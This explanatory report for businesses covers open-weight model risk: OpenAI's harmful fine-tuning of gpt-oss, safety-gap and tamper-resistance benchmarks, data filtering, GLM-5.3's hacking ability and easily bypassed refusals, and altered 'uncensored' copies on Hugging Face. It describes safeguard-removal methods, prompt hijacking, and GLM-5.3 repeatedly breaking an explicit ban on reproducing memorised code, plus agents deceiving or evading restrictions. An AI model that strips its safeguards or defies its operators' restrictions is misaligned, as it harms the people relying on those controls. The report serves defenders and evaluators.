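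Part of the altered model's improvement over the released model came from ending its refusals. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered one beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the altered model still fell short of a strong human expert's score of 54%, even after the team added training aimed at its weakness on that test. In four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

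The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model did slightly better than the original on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error and both scored below o3. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed for reasons such as mismanaging its time, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

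OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, along with factors such as the likely attackers and the available safeguards.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology. The model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests how well models spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the remaining margin depended heavily on that skill.

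The comparison with other open models also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work and raised the baseline, so gpt-oss looked like less of an advance. The team did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so it probably understated their capabilities, which supports the claim that gpt-oss added little. But as Wallace and colleagues warn, small increases can still add up to a dangerous level of capability if each developer considers only how much its own release adds. They recommend weighing absolute risk as well.

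All these comparisons date from mid-2025, when OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, in November 2026, GPT-6 Cyber, a model specifically for security work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the gap between open-weight and closed models as considerably narrower than it was, and newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 are far more capable than gpt-oss. The failures in the simulated networks, in particular, don't show how current models would perform, though the method is still useful.

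### Assessing what a model could become

The study's main lesson is that anyone assessing a model that people can alter should ask what it could do after alteration. Tse and colleagues make the same point about releases, saying that the developer has to consider a range of possible later versions. People can produce these versions by training the model further, editing its weights directly, changing its internal states while it runs, compressing it, merging it with another model or training a second model to imitate it. Ordinary tests, in which evaluators ask the released model questions and read its answers, give only a lower bound on what the worst version could do.

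A firm's own worst case depends on what the model can do inside its systems. If the insurer in the earlier example hosts gpt-oss-120b as an assistant for its claims staff, it should restrict the assistant's ability to approve payments, because that restriction will work even if someone tampers with the weights.

OpenAI warns that even with the unaltered model, enterprises may have to add safeguards to match the protection around its managed models. In its tests, gpt-oss-120b declined prohibited requests about as reliably as o4-mini, a closed model, but was worse at following the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) when a user tried to override them. It resisted 78% of these attempts, compared with 92% for o4-mini. A firm that relies on a system prompt to control its assistant should test for this weakness before it worries about skilled attackers.

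### Measuring the safety gap

In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues published software, described in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, that estimates a model's safety gap. They define this gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would itself be a security risk. The team multiplies two safer measurements instead:

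effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless science that it answers correctly. The software measures accuracy by checking which of the four options the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal cannot hide the model's knowledge.

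Suppose a large model answers 3% of harmful questions and gets 85% of the science right. Its score is 0.03 × 0.85, or about 0.03. If it answers 95% of them once its safeguards are removed, the score rises to 0.81, a gap of 0.78. A small model that answers the same percentages of harmful questions but has only 55% accuracy would go from 0.02 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5.

Those figures are close to what the team found in Meta's Llama 3 family. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-weight model to about 85% in the 405-billion-weight model. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The originals scored below 0.05 at every size, except for one 70-billion-weight model that complied more readily. A developer that tested only the originals would have seen almost no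 increase in danger with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

The individual scores are less reliable than the trend. Random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest model's 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge. The product of the two measurements will also be too high if a model does worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place.

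Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning made the models' answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. A method that needed no training caused hardly any loss, so a buyer cannot assume that an altered model will be too poor to use.

A firm can roughly estimate what a model could do without its safeguards by testing the intact model, because accuracy barely changed when the team removed them. For example, an insurer worried about fraud by its own staff could test how well a model drafts realistic repair invoices, a harmless task in itself, and assume that the model would be equally good at forging them if it never refused. The estimate can be too low if someone trains the model further in the skill, as OpenAI did in biology.

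### TamperBench and the defences

Dombrowski and colleagues studied models with ordinary refusal training. Researchers have also proposed dozens of defences meant to make refusals harder to remove, but have tested them in so many different ways that the results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

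The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six trained it on harmful data, and one changed its internal states while it ran. For each model and kind of tampering, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, since a real attacker would also try more than once.

An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful), based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. To measure retained usefulness, the team gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score. Without that condition, the models rated most harmful would have included some too damaged to be useful. When the team aimed only for harmfulness, one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

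Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90, too close together to guide a purchase. Some smaller models did a little better. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the harmful kinds of tampering, compared with 0.84 for the same model before its final stages of training, partly because its harmful answers were poorer. In the Llama family, the fully trained versions usually did worse than the earlier ones, so the final training does not reliably make a model more resistant.

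Two of the five added defences helped somewhat. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst-case harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering, a loss few businesses would accept. CRL, which changes how a model represents harmful requests internally, preserved the model's general ability but made almost no difference against deliberate tampering. After harmless fine-tuning, however, the model scored 0.26 for harm with CRL and 0.35 without any added defence. A firm that plans to fine-tune and doesn't expect its own staff to tamper with the model deliberately might find CRL more useful than TAR.

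The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. A defence called Booster held one Qwen model's harm score to 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model, but this figure is optimistic because the team chose Booster's settings with that attack in mind. The weaker attack is still relevant to companies, which might accidentally include a small share of harmful examples when they train a model on old customer emails.

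Larger models were no safer in a preliminary check. After harmful fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families.

These results fit a wider pattern. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but other teams find that the best defences fail after several hundred training steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, usually after a small batch of examples. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple attacks without fine-tuning can also defeat published defences.

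### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filters on the training text. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspect biological terms. The strictest filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the final training stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

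On a form of the biology test that makes guessing harder, the filtered models did no better than chance, but filtering did not harm their general abilities. The researchers then trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood all of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

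The ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The biological texts they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost their makers over $200,000. Nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

The protection fails when the model can look the information up, because filtering removes facts but not the ability to use text the model is given. The researchers tested this with 1,000 biology questions they wrote from summaries of scientific papers. A filtered model answered well when it was given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped it from using the summary, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

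One reply is that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, and that the same may be true of models. A model that is ignorant of a field could therefore still be less useful to an attacker, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

Many company assistants search documents, so a business cannot rely for long on gaps in a model's knowledge. A chemical manufacturer might choose a model with little knowledge of toxic compounds and then connect it to the firm's laboratory files. The firm would have to control who can use the assistant and which files it can open.

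Lightly filtering training data may have no effect. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data to remove hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on how it is done.

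Missing information may explain only part of why the stricter filtering worked. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rewriting the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models, without changing how they behave, can change which of them relearns the material faster. Other work is more encouraging about filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which saves useful text around a dangerous passage. *DETER* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that this finer filtering becomes more effective in larger models, which matters because the *Deep Ignorance* models were small and weaker than other open models of their size.

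### What a buyer can infer from a claim of tamper resistance

A buyer should assume that a determined person with a model's weights can remove its refusals, because no published defence gives good reason to think otherwise. A developer's claim of tamper resistance may still be informative, depending on what the developer tested.

| Developer's claim | What a buyer may infer | Evidence to ask for |
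|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | The released version refused in the developer's tests | Refusal rates after harmless fine-tuning and after deliberate tampering |
| The safeguards survive thousands of training steps | They survived the attacks that the developer tried | The kinds of tampering and range of settings, an outside team's results, and the model's usefulness with and without the defence |
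| We filtered the training data | The model may know less about the filtered subjects | The subjects, the amount of text removed, and tests after retraining and with documents supplied |
| Even an altered version is not dangerous | The altered versions stayed below the developer's threshold on that date | The threshold, the comparison models and the resources of the imagined attacker |
| Outside experts reviewed our tests | The experts examined what the developer showed them | The scope of the review, the advice the developer rejected and any control it had over publication |

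The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the model's training text, and leaves filters for specific harms to future models. These measures are sensible, but they give a buyer no reason to think the model lacks knowledge of, say, cyberattacks.

OpenAI's outside review shows how much detail a buyer can reasonably request, and what even a careful developer may withhold. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine. Both organisations published an account of what happened to the recommendations. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and could recommend only changes feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model.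 A buyer who reads that experts reviewed a model should find out what question the experts answered, and ask the developer what result would have stopped the release.

How much tamper resistance should matter to a firm depends on how it will use the model. It matters somewhat if the firm plans to fine-tune, because a resistant model may lose less safety by accident. It matters little if the firm will run the weights unchanged, because an intruder who can replace the whole model does not need to defeat its safeguards. It hardly matters for a managed model that offers no fine-tuning. Open models can still expose managed ones to some risk, because attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

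If two open-weight models suit the insurer equally well, it can fine-tune both on the same 2,000 customer replies, run its release test on each before and after, and prefer the one that loses less safety while still doing the job. The developers' benchmarks can't measure that loss, because neither developer has the insurer's data.

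## GLM-5.3: a highly capable open-weight model with weak safeguards

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI concluded that even an altered version would stay below its threshold for severe risk. A year later, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had warned was very good at hacking. Outside evaluators have since confirmed its hacking ability and found that its refusals do little to stop people from using it for attacks.

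### A two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities (security flaws in software). According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. KrASIA describes a looser restriction that applied to the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions and gave verified users access too.

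Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's results.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
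| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By these figures GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but much worse at exploiting them.

The delay gave defenders a chance to find flaws before criminals had the same tool. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But a fix protects a business only after it is installed, and a firm that updates its software once a month could easily have installed nothing during the two-week delay. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of attacks.

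It is unclear whether the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or modification, covers GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions a 320-billion-parameter model that Z.ai released under that licence. But according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the MIT licence may belong to a smaller model. A firm should read the licence that comes with the exact files it downloads, and keep a dated copy.

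### Mixed findings on GLM-5.2

The most detailed evidence on how GLM models handle dangerous requests is about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes roughly what a self-hosting firm would get. Z.ai's own service might behave differently.

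CAISI first gave the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals), and the model still refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

The model behaved very differently as an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a long series of actions. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which requires a working attack on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious. This is hard for any developer to solve, because a criminal and the engineer who has to fix the flaw may make exactly the same request.

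GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. CAISI tried 31 public attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. A firm whose assistant reads customers' emails may care more about hijacking than about biology questions, and could reasonably prefer GLM-5.2 to another open-weight model on these results.

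Z.ai overstated GLM-5.2's ability. It placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test, which no developer could have trained on. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 therefore needed outside checks.

### The evaluations of GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

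Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit (an attack that uses a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Mythos Preview in 56, or 14%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

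Because software can easily retry, an attacker's overall chance of success can be higher than the 12% rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, ten would give a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real attempts on the same flaw are not independent, and the model may fail every time on some flaws, so the true figure for a particular target could be much lower.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

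In October the security research firm Irregular reported testing GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular used the official, unmodified weights. GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three it used one compromised application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network and coordinated work across several machines.

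Irregular also examined how the model reached its answers. In one set of tests, researchers planted flaws in open-source software for the model to find. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, memory of the original code helped GLM-5.3. No rule forbade this, and closed models did it too. In a second set of tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from writing out code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and used it to get the right answer.

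Memorization may therefore inflate scores on tests built from public code. A firm that wants GLM-5.3 to check its private software should plant some flaws in that software and count how many the model finds.

### How much weight the evaluations deserve

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues publicly for restrictions on dangerous models, so it has two reasons to stress the danger of GLM-5.3. But other results support its claim about the model's ability. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the two organisations may have run the test differently. CAISI had measured only 21% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute, another government body, also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*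 (2026).

CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that was considering measures against Chinese AI developers. Its July report is more credible because it included several findings in GLM-5.2's favour.

The range of 64% to 100% has less independent support. Irregular's finding of no refusals is broadly consistent with it, as is CAISI's experience with agent tasks on GLM-5.2. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks moderately well, so different requests and techniques could give a much lower figure. The comparison with Claude is also between an open-weight model and a managed one protected by its provider. A firm could narrow the difference, at least for its own users, by adding filters around GLM-5.3.

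All these results come from models with their trained refusals intact. A prompt that gets around a refusal doesn't change the weights, so the next user meets the same refusal. Someone who tampers with the model to remove its refusals has to do it only once, and the change applies to every later request to that copy. CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested prompting alone. The difference between prompting and tampering matters less than usual for GLM-5.3, because an attacker has little reason to tamper with a model that already complies with requests to build exploits.

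### The gap between open and closed models

To measure the gap, evaluators usually find the earliest closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different tasks. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance of success to 91%.

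In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The other was a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
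| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined score across subjects; matches GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests; matches Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; matches Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network; matches Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, as AsiaOne reported | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability; leading American systems | About 4 months |

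For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer network tests. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the closed models are. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were among the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and in July it would not predict whether open-weight models would match them. If Anthropic's exploit test is a fair guide, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in under five months. Closed models have since improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, against GLM-5.3's three of 13, though the scenarios were not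 identical.

### The dispute over open weights

The argument over releasing such models began before GLM-5.3. In July another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military, which relies on it.

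Open weights attract firms because they offer privacy, customisation and continuity. AISI adds that some safety research needs access to weights. Anthropic's customers lost continuity in June 2026, when the US government ordered the company to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in a dispute over a jailbreak. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again after about two weeks, but Fable 5, the version open to everyone, was still unavailable.

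Defenders also benefit from a capable model that doesn't refuse security work. Hugging Face used a self-hosted model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the intrusion into its systems. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers lose control of them on release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run open models.

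Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category, though critics sometimes overstate its position. It called instead for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model) and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests would have to come before release to make a difference, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out.

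Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the same tool. In software, defenders can scan and repair their own code, sometimes before an attacker sees it. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. So an argument for releasing models that are good at hacking may not apply to models that are good at biology.

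The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims often take months to discover a breach, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider. Lawfare argues instead that governments cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors and should concentrate on improving security.

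### A firm that hosts the model

GLM-5.3 has 700 billion weights, which need about 700 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. That is nearly nine times the memory of the single processor that can run gpt-oss-120b, so many firms would have to run it on rented servers or through a hosting company.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples runs GLM-5.3 as an agent that looks for flaws in its claims software. The model is a sensible candidate because it is good at the task and the code never leaves the insurer's servers. But the insurer will then have an agent inside its network that can break into computers and rarely refuses to. In Irregular's simulations, the model attacked because the researchers told it to. The insurer's agent might also attack on the instructions of a dishonest employee or an outsider who had hijacked it, or it might ignore a restriction in order to finish its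 work.

The insurer can't rely on written instructions to prevent this, given how GLM-5.3 treated Irregular's ban on memorised code. If the agent must not touch the live claims system, it should have no network connection to that system. The agent can work on a copy of the code in a separate network, with its own temporary password and access to only the few outside addresses it needs. Blocking the most obvious route is not enough, because the model has shown it can look for others. A person should approve any change outside that network, and records of the agent's actions should go to a system it cannot alter.

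Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. The insurer could give the agent 100 routine tasks, each with a harmless but forbidden shortcut, and count how often it takes the shortcut. If it never does, the true rate is probably below 3%. That risk might be acceptable for an agent that drafts bug reports but not for one that can change working software.

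A topic filter would be of limited use here because it would block the security work the insurer wants the model for. Limiting access to a few named engineers is more practical. For tasks such as drafting letters to policyholders, the insurer should choose a model with less hacking ability, because the extra skill adds risk without improving the letters.

With a managed model, the provider might notice and stop an attack that the insurer had missed. The insurer would still need most of the same controls, because any capable agent with access to live systems can do damage. AsiaOne cites a Reuters review of at least 20 studies that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. The review found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, whereas agents at American companies had.

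### A firm that may face attacks

Criminals can use GLM-5.3 to attack the insurer even if the insurer decides not to adopt the model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private AI agents to help criminals with many stages of an attack, so that one person could manage a team of agents that break into a network and spread through it. Cost is a small obstacle, since AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude models that performed similarly.

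The simulations probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. AISI's networks had no active defenders or security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. But many real companies also have weak defences, and automation lets an attacker try a large number of them. In August, before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

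For most firms, the urgent change is to install security updates faster. ExploitBench gives a model a flawed program and the update that repairs it, the same material an attacker has when a software maker publishes a fix. GLM-5.3's improvement on that test suggests attackers will need less time to turn a published fix into a working attack. If the insurer takes 30 days to update its internet-facing systems, it should aim to do so in a few days. It should also scan its own code with a capable model, open or closed, to find flaws before attackers do.

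If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, by the middle of 2027 attackers will be able to download models that hack as well as today's best closed ones, so a security programme that takes two years is too slow. The insurer has to pay for this work whichever model it chooses, so it should leave the cost out when comparing a self-hosted model with a managed one.

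## Altered copies of models on Hugging Face

Someone who wants an open-weight model without its refusals doesn't have to remove them, because other people publish copies with the work already done. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a coined word for a model whose refusals someone has edited out), as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*. They included many versions of familiar models. People have published hundreds of altered copies of gpt-oss alone, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

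A business that would never look for such a copy can still end up running one by mistake.

### What the count shows

腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) puts the number of public models on Hugging Face at 2.96 million at the end of July. The 6,500 tagged models were about one in 450 of these. About 86% of models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads ever, and 1.5% account for 99% of all downloads. A tag shows only what the uploader chose to write, so the count is weak evidence of how many people use altered models or how well the alterations work.

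Wider searches give higher counts. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues searched for telltale words in several languages and went through the accounts of known producers. They found 12,360 relevant repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026, but only 3,471 held original altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies of altered models, and the rest held merged models and training datasets. A language model sorted the search results and rejected 30% as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions by hand.

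*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 models without proper safeguards by July 2025, including models that nobody had altered. The most popular, with about 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French developer Mistral that never had safety training. The paper's download totals therefore overstate the demand for models whose refusals were deliberately removed.

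The alterations usually work. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had classed as uncensored and 22 they had classed as safe. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, and the safe models answered 23%. Newer altered models may comply more often. Stokel-Walker reports that the uploader of one altered GLM-5.3 advertises a refusal rate of 7.5%, and that after researchers removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's tests.

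The supply is also growing faster. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 original altered models published per month before a tool that automates safeguard removal came out in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards.

### What Hugging Face forbids and removes

As of May 2026, Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' record of the policy, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. ConductAtlas notes that the company also reserves the right to act case by case against risks outside its listed categories. Hugging Face can make a model less visible, ask the owner to make it private, require users to accept conditions before downloading it, or disable access.

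The policy leaves a lot to judgement. A model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but so will many unaltered models, and whoever removed the refusals may have had another purpose.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The advertised purpose alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because other accounts still offered models for offensive security work, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers say they tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the others.

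Lin and colleagues found that 16.5% of the models they identified carried a "not for all audiences" tag, which they treat as a sign that the platform had flagged a violation. But the tag is weak evidence of enforcement. According to Hugging Face, anyone can propose it, the model's owner decides whether to accept it, and visitors can click past the resulting warning.

Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove its copies. Garcia and colleagues found that others had repackaged each original altered model 2.4 times on average, often under different accounts. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from the site, but copies of its models are still in circulation. Lin and colleagues traced a third of the models they found to other hosting platforms. A firm therefore can't rely on takedowns to keep altered models out, though a takedown may make one harder to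 find by accident.

### Misuse risk or legitimate tool

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to making the altered models available to everyone. The developer of one removal tool replies that an altered model simply answers questions and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

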